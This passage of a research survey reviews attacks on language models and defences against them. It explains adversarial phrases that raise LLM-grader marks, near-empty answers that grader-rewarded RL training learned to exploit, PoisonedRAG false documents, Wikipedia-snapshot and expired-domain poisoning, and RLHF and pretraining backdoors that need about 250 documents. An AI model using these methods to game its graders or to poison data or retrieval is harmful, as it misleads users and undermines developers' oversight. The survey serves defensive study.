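where P(k | x) is the probability that the model gives text x the mark k. If the model is equally likely to give a text 3 or 4, the mark is 3.5. The attacker can therefore measure small improvements.

The attacker doesn't need access to the real grader. Raina and colleagues used FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters, as a surrogate. They tried every word in an English word list, kept the one that raised the average result most, and then searched for the next word in the same way. They needed only 40 summaries of news-type passages for one set of phrases and 24 chatbot replies for the other. Phrases of four words had these effects on the surrogate:

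| What the model grades | Mark before | Mark after | Comparisons won before | Comparisons won after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 | 4.74 | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Chatbot replies, overall quality | 2.93 | 4.63 | 50.0% | 53.9% |
| Chatbot replies, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 50.0% | 54.1% |

Comparison is much harder to manipulate than marking, perhaps because the phrase has to work regardless of what the other text is. But comparing every pair of 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 queries, while marking them one at a time takes 16.

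The scoring phrases transferred well to Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 when the models graded the continuity of chatbot replies. They transferred less well to the stronger models when those models graded overall quality, and the results for summaries were mixed.

The phrases read oddly, so Raina and colleagues tried to detect them by their perplexity. In one of the best cases, the filter caught 85% of the altered texts, and 79% of the texts it flagged were altered. Half of the texts in this test contained a phrase, so these figures imply that the filter also flagged about 23% of the unaltered texts. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 students cheated this way, the filter would catch eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 230 others.

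### Near-empty answers that graders accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across a simpler weakness while training a model with reinforcement learning. A second model graded each answer against a correct reference answer, and the first model received a reward when the grader judged that the two matched. The training collapsed when the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They had become generic opening lines with no solution, and the grader kept accepting them. Training had reinforced these openings because they earned rewards, without anyone trying to attack the grader.

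Zhao and colleagues then gave various graders ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, punctuation marks and opening lines in several languages. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical. None of the ten answers solves anything, so accepting one is always an error.

| Grader | Accepted on average | Accepted in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
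| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with extra near-empty examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The worst case is the highest rate for any one answer on any one collection. The rates behind the averages differ widely between subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the near-empty answers on a collection covering many subjects, but 25.6% on a collection of high-school mathematics problems.

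Larger graders were not consistently safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest near-empty answers, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were close to random. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters graded ordinary answers well and accepted fairly few near-empty ones. The rate of false acceptances rose again at 32 and 72 billion parameters.

A possible reason, according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), is that a grader may solve the question itself instead of assessing the given answer, and that larger models do this more. One of Zhao and colleagues' tests partly supports this. When they removed the question from the prompt and left only the answer and the reference, the 72-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the high-school problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended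 reasoning questions. Graders also often need the question to judge open-ended answers, so removing it is mainly useful for mathematics.

Fine-tuning was more reliable. The last grader in the table was trained on 160,000 graded answers and another 20,000 that contained only a solution's first sentence and were labelled as wrong. It still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. Most of the improvement came from the 160,000 ordinary examples, which alone reduced the average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The other 20,000 mattered more for the worst case. Zhao and colleagues kept the ten test answers out of the training data. However, they did not test the fine-tuned grader against an attacker searching for new answers that would fool it, and defences tested only against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt.

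### False documents in a searched collection

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called the retriever finds the documents most relevant to the question, and the language model bases its answer on them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) attacks such systems by adding false documents to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia or publishing web pages. Unlike poisoning the training data, this leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

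The retriever turns the question Q and each document T into embeddings and computes

score(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T produce the embeddings and Sim measures their similarity. The system then gives the language model the documents with the highest scores, in this case the top five.

The attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it. A false document has to score highly enough for the retriever to select it and cause the language model to give the false answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues write a separate part for each purpose and join the two. To produce the part that causes the false answer, they have GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words supporting it. They then ask GPT-4 the question with this passage as its only source. If it doesn't give the false answer, they have it write another passage. This took between one and three attempts on average.

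To get the passage retrieved, the attacker puts the question in front of it, because no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. The attacker therefore doesn't need to query the retriever or the language model under attack, or see the documents already in the collection.

They added five false documents for each of 100 questions per collection, working in batches of ten questions. The last three columns show how often PaLM 2, a Google model, gave the false answer:

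| Collection | Original documents | Question only | False passage only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 3% | 69% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 6% | 100% | 99% |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 2% | 57% | 91% |

GPT-4 gave the false answer 97%, 93% and 92% of the time. Adding the question made no difference on HotpotQA, where the retriever found nearly all the false passages without it. On Natural Questions, the retriever found 48% of the false passages without the question and 96% with it.

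Only five of the 2.7 million documents were poisoned, but the language model received just five documents per question, and on average 4.8 of those were false. When the system retrieved more than five, the additional documents were genuine and the attack worked less often.

The success rates are also slightly too high. Zou, Geng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained the false answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When they read the responses themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

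### Better retrieval and other defences

The attacker has to predict the question, but a rough match is often enough. When Zou, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions before the search, PaLM 2 still gave the false answer 87%, 93% and 79% of the time on the three collections. Perplexity was little help in finding the false documents, because GPT-4 had written them in fluent English. Two more advanced systems that check whether the retrieved documents are relevant were somewhat safer, but the attack still succeeded 73% to 87% of the time, since the false documents were about the right subject. An agent that could search several times before answering gave the false answer 52% to 72% of the time.

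Later papers found larger drops in the attacks' effectiveness. Baolei Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The attacks worked well on standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions of them. More complex systems, including agents, were still vulnerable. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), systems built on Claude were markedly more resistant than others in this benchmark. *Confundo* (2026) reports that slight rephrasing can halve the effectiveness of existing attacks, a much bigger effect than in the original tests. It warns that developers who test only with these attacks may wrongly conclude that their systems are safe.

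A reranker can also help. This is a second model that examines the retrieved documents more closely and reorders them before the language model receives them. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) found that adding one greatly reduced the success of existing attacks, including PoisonedRAG. The paper also describes appending the question to every candidate document before reranking, so that the false documents lose the advantage of containing a copy of it.

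*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested more recent language models, though on only 15 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3 in 7 of them (46.7%), against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9 and against Llama 4 in 14. With so few scenarios, the true rate for GPT-5.3 could be from about 25% to 70%, so the test can't rank it against Claude. Llama 4 does appear more vulnerable. The paper counts safety violations separately from successful attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one violation, compared with 14 for Llama 4.

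The same paper reports that combining embeddings with another search method is a simple defence against an attack that needs the retriever to select particular documents together. The retriever selected them together 38% of the time when it used embeddings alone, and never when it used both methods. If the other method matches keywords, as is common, the defence would probably do less against PoisonedRAG, whose documents contain the exact words of the question.

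A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a defence gives users better answers. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison and each defence. Some defences prevented the attacker's answer on some questions but caused it on others. If a defence prevents 30 false answers and introduces 10, the success rate reflects only the net reduction of 20, not the 10 errors the defence caused. Dahal and Xiong also found that the ranking of defences can depend on the criterion used to judge answers, which matters when an answer may mention a false claim without endorsing it.

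### Larger models

Rando and colleagues point out that newer models may be harder to attack on average and still fail badly against the best attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families of models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* to separate the effect of size from other improvements. The Pythia models they used as classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models on up to six classification tasks and attacked them by adding tokens to the end of each text. One of the three attacks used gradients, and the other two needed only queries.

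Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks. The gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on nearly all film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task of comparing the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews but not on spam.

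Adversarial training (training on attacked examples) helped much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of the model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Alzantot and colleagues had gained almost nothing from retraining on a single batch of altered texts, though against a different kind of attack.

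Larger models reached the same level of robustness in fewer rounds, but used more computation in total because each round required more. They were also more robust when the attacker inserted the tokens slightly before the end of the text. No model was reliably robust to tokens at the beginning. Jia and Liang's retrained reading comprehension model had failed in a similar way when they moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph.

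Howe and colleagues also found that when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep succeeding 2% of the time. This was true at every model size they tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so defence might eventually take less computation than attack, but that extrapolates beyond the models tested.

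### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more steps without retraining them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computation makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, or give the correct answer plus one. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given attack length, the success rate usually approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions hidden in web pages.

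Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a set number of tokens or prompting the model to continue if it stopped too soon. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. The developer's prompt included an explicit rule against following instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to apply it. A user of a poisoned RAG system can't give such a clear rule, because nothing marks the false documents as false.

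Neither group found much benefit when the attacker asked for harmful information. In Zaremba and colleagues' test, another language model had up to 25 tries to rephrase each request, and it usually succeeded within a few, however long the target reasoned. It often removed any sign of harmful intent and asked for general information that OpenAI's rules might allow. The model judging the answers could still count these as successful attacks, so the result partly reflects the difficulty of defining harm.

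People found o1-preview harder to attack when it reasoned for longer. Forty testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to make it break its content rules at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The average stayed between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three levels in between, so the improvement was not steady.

Reasoning helped graders even less reliably. Zhao and colleagues had two Qwen2.5 graders reason before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. The share of near-empty answers accepted fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, for example because of adversarial training. This might explain some of the mixed results, though the smaller grader was the more robust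 of the two before reasoning was added.

An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this and made o1-mini easier to fool, while o1-preview was much more resistant. A developer can watch for unusually short reasoning.

Longer reasoning creates a different risk if the attacker can read it. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something secret, the chance that L tokens reveal it is at least

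1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues searched the reasoning itself for secret keys that the developer had put in the prompt. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of attacks that failed to expose the key fell by roughly 60% as the reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Many providers hide the reasoning from users, but they point out that attackers can sometimes reconstruct it with carefully written prompts.

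## How poison reaches the training data of large language models, 2023 to 2026

Someone who adds a false document to a collection that a chatbot searches can affect its answers almost at once, but a poisoner has to get text into the training data before the developers train the model. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that most poisoning research assumes the attacker can do this. How hard it is depends on where the developers get their data. Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, while post-training uses examples and judgements that people submit.

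### Buying expired web addresses

Some datasets are too large, or legally too risky, to distribute as files, so their publishers release a list of web addresses and each user downloads the content. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with captions, for training models that connect images with text. Users may not get the same images that the publisher saw. A domain name, the part of a web address that someone pays to register, expires when the owner stops paying. An attacker can then buy it and put different images at the listed addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's images with the original captions.

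An attacker can cheaply buy expired domains that once hosted images listed in a training dataset. Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets and found that less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each one, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. Even new datasets are exposed, because collecting one can take a year and some domains expire in the meantime. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

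To check that people still downloaded the older datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (Their server returned an error message instead of an image.)

They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten words, such as "apple". For each word, they took 1,000 images whose captions contained it and replaced them all with copies of a single unrelated picture. Each set of 1,000 was 0.00025% of the dataset. For six of the ten words, a model trained on this copy labeled the unrelated picture with the chosen word. They found no sign that anyone had actually carried out such an attack.

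The publisher of an image dataset can prevent poisoning through changed images by adding a cryptographic hash to each entry, a short code calculated from the image that no longer matches if the image changes. Six of the datasets now include hashes. But checking hashes also rejects images that a website has merely resized. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

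### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Most training text for language models comes from snapshots, which are saved copies of many web pages. Buying a domain afterwards doesn't change a snapshot, but anyone can edit Wikipedia before its snapshot is made. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, yet an edit stays in the snapshot permanently if it is there when the snapshot program copies the article.

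When Carlini and colleagues did their study, English Wikipedia started a new snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The program took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would reach a particular article:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀),

where t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, t′₀ the start of the previous one, and t′ the time at which the previous one reached the article. If the program took nine hours to reach an article last time, it will probably take about nine hours again.

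An attacker must edit an article before the snapshot, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to undo the change first. The researchers expected an attacker to time the edit to within about an hour of the right moment, allowing for all the uncertainty in their estimates. About 32% of the edits that volunteers undo last longer than that. They estimated that an attacker who chose the best time to edit could poison 6.5% of the articles.

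The researchers calculated the 6.5% figure from 18 months of edit records and made no edits themselves. Wikipedia would probably block an attacker who tried to change that many articles, so 6.5% is too high a forecast for a mass attack. It may be too low for a few chosen articles, since the attacker could repeat an edit after a volunteer undid it. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

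Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, which the researchers estimated would protect 89.5% of them. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would remove about four-fifths of the vandalism that snapshots now contain.

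Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents would affect about 0.004% of the corpus. But English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so 6.5% of them would still be far more than the roughly 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant their backdoors.

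### Posting comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who owns no websites and doesn't know which pages developers will use, but posts comments on as many pages as possible with automated tools. To estimate how many of these comments would end up in a training set, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies 97% of the documents available for the Dolma 3 training set. They replaced existing comments with their own question-and-answer pairs, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the same kind of processing used for Dolma 3.

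| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

The filters accept or reject whole pages, so a comment gets through if the rest of the page is good enough. Pages with planted comments passed the last three steps only slightly less often than pages with their original comments (5.5% versus 7.2%).

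At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker picking pages at random would need to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, since about 4% of those get through. Both numbers hold only if the attacker can post wherever there are comments, which is optimistic. Only 23% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues catalogued let people post without an account, and many sites try to block automated posts. The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, to avoid harming anyone.

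They also examined automated advertising, which lets a stranger pay to put text on other people's pages, but this route failed. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because the advertisements load only when someone opens the page in a browser. Even when they loaded pages in a browser, none of the text they could extract came from an advertiser.

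A comment that reaches the corpus may still have no effect on the model. Graf and colleagues tested this by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short claims favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The largest model favoured the promoted company 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poison, and 71.2% when 0.01% were. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, leaving the two poisoned models at 53.6% and 54.6%, compared with 51.3% for the clean model.

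These models needed far more than 250 poisoned comments. The largest one trained on about 52 billion tokens, and even 0.001% of that is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. The experiments therefore show that comments can shift a small model's preferences, but not that 250 comments could plant a backdoor.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, 65.3% of documents with a planted claim still contained it after rewriting. A backdoor trigger made of a nonsense string survived in only 6.7% of documents, and passages of random characters survived in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore removes artificial-looking poison much more reliably than fluent falsehoods.

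### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by putting fluent but false medical information into a popular training dataset. A small amount was enough to produce harmful models. AMPLYFI (2025), a market-intelligence company, gives the share as 0.001%, the same as the lowest share Graf and colleagues tried. Alber and colleagues put the text into the dataset themselves, so they tested the effect of misinformation once it was there, but not how easily an outsider could get it past the filters.

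Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers instead of searching the training data. Their algorithm compares the answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between, for example, drugs and diseases. If a model recommends a drug for a disease and the graph doesn't link the two, the algorithm can flag the answer. Because the relationships in the graph are fixed, it cannot be corrupted by the same false web pages, as a second language model could. But the algorithm may flag a correct treatment that is too new to be in the graph, and it can't check advice that doesn't reduce to a relationship between two listed items.

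### Submitting examples for fine-tuning

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and some of it comes directly from the public, so an attacker may need only an account and some examples to poison it. OpenAI has trained on prompts that users typed into its website, and the organisers of Super-NaturalInstructions, an open collection of tasks with written instructions, encourage anyone to contribute.

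In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used this route to make models treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They wanted the effect to carry over to tasks they had not poisoned. Wallace and colleagues had earlier used second-order gradients to design concealed poison, but that would have taken too much computation for models with billions of parameters, so the 2023 team looked for a way of choosing examples that needed less.

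They started from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase, much like the early spam filters. If it trains on a text with the label "positive", the trigger's weight goes up in proportion to

x_T (1 − p),

where x_T is the number of times the trigger occurs in the text and p is the probability of "positive" that the classifier gave before the update. A text that mentions James Bond three times and has p = 0.2 gives 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. One that mentions him once and has p = 0.9 gives 0.1, so the first text moves the weight 24 times as far. The best poison therefore repeats the trigger and looks negative to the model. Wan and colleagues took existing texts, replaced people's names with the trigger, and ranked the results by

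φ(x) = Norm(x_T) − Norm(p),

where Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. They estimated p with an instruction-tuned model of their own, so they didn't need access to the victim.

An attacker who can choose the labels takes very negative texts from the top of this ranking and labels them "positive". For clean-label poison, the attacker can rank only texts that are truly positive, and the highest-ranked of these tend to be only mildly positive. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and spread 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the total, over five of them. They tested the models on negative texts about James Bond from 13 other tasks, including spotting insults and hate speech. With changed labels, the models called 92.8% of these texts positive. With clean labels, the figure was 55.6%, rising to 77.6% with 400 poisoned examples. Accuracy on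 ordinary texts did not change. Training a model to treat James Bond as negative also worked, with an error rate of 81%.

Larger models were easier to poison in this way. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the 770-million-parameter model, and the 11-billion-parameter model made about as many as the 3-billion-parameter one. Wan and colleagues warn that poisoning may therefore become a bigger problem over time. But their other attack, which aimed to make a model give useless output on any task whenever the trigger appeared, was less effective on the largest model. It lowered that model's scores by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model.

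This second attack worked much better when the attacker could poison many tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model lost when the phrase appeared. Spreading the same number of examples over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who can contribute to only one or two datasets would therefore gain little from this method.

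Developers can remove some of this poison by discarding examples that a partly trained model still gets badly wrong. In one test, discarding the worst 6.3% of the training set after two passes through the data removed half of the poisoned examples. Retraining on the rest lowered the error rate on James Bond texts to 35.2%, but it also reduced accuracy by 3.0%. After six passes, the model had learned the poison so well that removing half of the poisoned examples would have meant discarding 53.2% of the training set.

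### Labelling which answer is better

Many developers next pay people to compare pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these comparisons are used to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of answer people preferred. The language model then generates answers, and training makes it more likely to produce those that score well.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered an attacker who is one of the annotators. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The goal is to plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request containing that word.

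The reward model was easy to corrupt. On requests without the secret word, a clean reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher in 73% of pairs. Mislabelling 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered this to 42.5% on requests with the word, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model now scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Mislabelling 5% lowered it to 28.2%.

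The language model was much harder to corrupt. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker mislabelled about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000. One reason is that the attacker never writes the answers the language model learns from. During reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a harmful answer to a request with the secret word before the reward model can reward it. Mislabelling more comparisons makes the reward model reward such answers more reliably and puts more of the attacker's requests into reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators disagree so often.

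Poisoning 3% of the data was enough when the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder, but the backdoor then did little on other topics. Rando and Tramèr think it may be impractical for a real attacker to supply 5% of the comparisons. Even the 5% figure assumes that nobody checks the labels and that the developers reuse the annotators' requests during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but also more general. When Rando and Tramèr skipped it and only fine-tuned the model on the poisoned data, the backdoor did not extend to new requests.

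Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 models with a simpler method, direct preference optimisation. It trains the language model on the pairs of answers themselves, without a separate reward model, so the attacker's preferred text reaches the model directly. Their attacker also had more power than an annotator and could rewrite the preferred answer to mention a company or a political subject. They did this in 3% of the comparisons and added a short, ordinary question to the end of the request as the trigger. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in how often a model's answers mentioned the subject when the trigger was present:

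| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5, 9 billion parameters | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 3.4 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

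Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and the same model could resist poisoning on one subject and fail on another. The trigger mattered as much as the subject. Llama 3 mentioned Tesla 5.6 percentage points more often when the trigger was an ordinary question, but 93.6 points more often when it was a phrase unrelated to the conversation. A test with one trigger and one subject can therefore make a vulnerable model look safe.

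Fu and colleagues also varied the poison share r and fitted an equation to the frequency f with which each subject came up. For Tesla and the Qwen1.5 model it was

log f = 153.99 r − 7.36.

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, but the equation suggests otherwise. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.7, so a 0.1% share of poison would raise the frequency, which starts below 0.1%, by only about a sixth. The fit is also rough. At 3% poison, the equation predicts that Tesla comes up in about 6% of answers, far below the 64.8-point rise in the table.

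### Shared datasets and models

Developers who can't afford to collect their own data often download a dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters). Anyone who can publish on a sharing site can upload a poisoned one and wait for developers to download it. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can make coding agents take malicious actions, including running an attacker's code.

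Poisoning a coding agent is more serious than making a sentiment classifier miscount reviews, because the agent may have permission to change files and run programs on its user's computer. Hashes offer limited protection because they can show only that a file hasn't changed since its publisher released it, and a malicious publisher's file will also match its hash.

### Public campaigns to mislead AI systems

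In 2026, poisoning also became a form of protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a growing online movement that publishes false or corrupted material in the hope that future models will train on it and become less useful. A Reddit group devoted to the idea started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

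Its members had their best-known success when they posted a deliberately absurd story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. When people asked DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead, its AI summary repeated the story as fact. The error has since disappeared.

AdNews says the language model absorbed the story, but a search summary can repeat a new post without any training, as in the attacks on searched document collections. The false answer can then disappear once the search stops returning the post. The episode is therefore good evidence that volunteers can mislead a live search summary, but not that they changed a trained model. To show that, someone would have to ask a model trained after the posts appeared about the story, with search switched off, and compare its answers with those of a model that had not trained on the posts.

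Posts written to poison training data may never reach it. Reddit told AdNews that its recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. But it took no action against the poisoning group, because it considered the group's posts obvious satire.

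## Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples decides success, 2024 to 2026

An attacker must plant more texts as the training set grows if a backdoor requires a certain share of the data to be poisoned. If it requires only a certain number of poisoned examples, the same few hundred texts will work for both small and large models.

### Why large models looked safer

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Zhang and others planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. Zhang and others trained models of every size on the same amount of text, but developers normally use more text for larger models. A common rule from 2022 is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which comes to 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion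 for one with 13 billion. If a poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, 0.1% of the data is about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one. Few attackers could plant 155,000 documents, so large models seemed safer.

But larger models also learn from fewer examples. According to Souly and colleagues, Bowen and others concluded in 2024 that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. The James Bond experiments of Wan and colleagues suggested the same for models up to 3 billion parameters, though PoisonBench found no consistent effect of size. As models grow, the extra clean text they train on should dilute the poison, but they should also learn more from each poisoned example, and it was not obvious which effect would be larger.

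### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models to test whether the number or the share of poisoned documents decides success. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. In each of these eight settings, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

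The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. Gibberish is convenient to study because it can be measured during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be measured until the model has learned to refuse them.

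Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

For the largest model, the 250 documents came to

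250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, and 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data when it was trained on its usual amount. Their share was about 22 times lower for the largest model, yet the attack worked equally well. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 620 times as many documents for the largest model. Because attackers can edit or buy pages on the open web, a larger training set also gives them more places to put the 250 documents.

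The models also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through the training data, so halfway through training, a model of any size had processed about half of them. The models therefore learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, even though the larger ones had processed far more clean text by then.

The main comparison changes the model's size and the amount of data together, so their opposing effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and twice the usual data test dilution better because they keep the model's size fixed. Changing the amount of data made little difference there either, but these runs cover only a fourfold range.

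*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, stealing a user's data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models. The result makes a 250-document attack on a frontier model more plausible, but doesn't show that such an attack could plant complex behaviour.

### Changing how the poison is mixed in

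Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from a saved copy and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Success was similar when the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, even though reaching that number takes fifty times as much text at 0.1% as at 5%.

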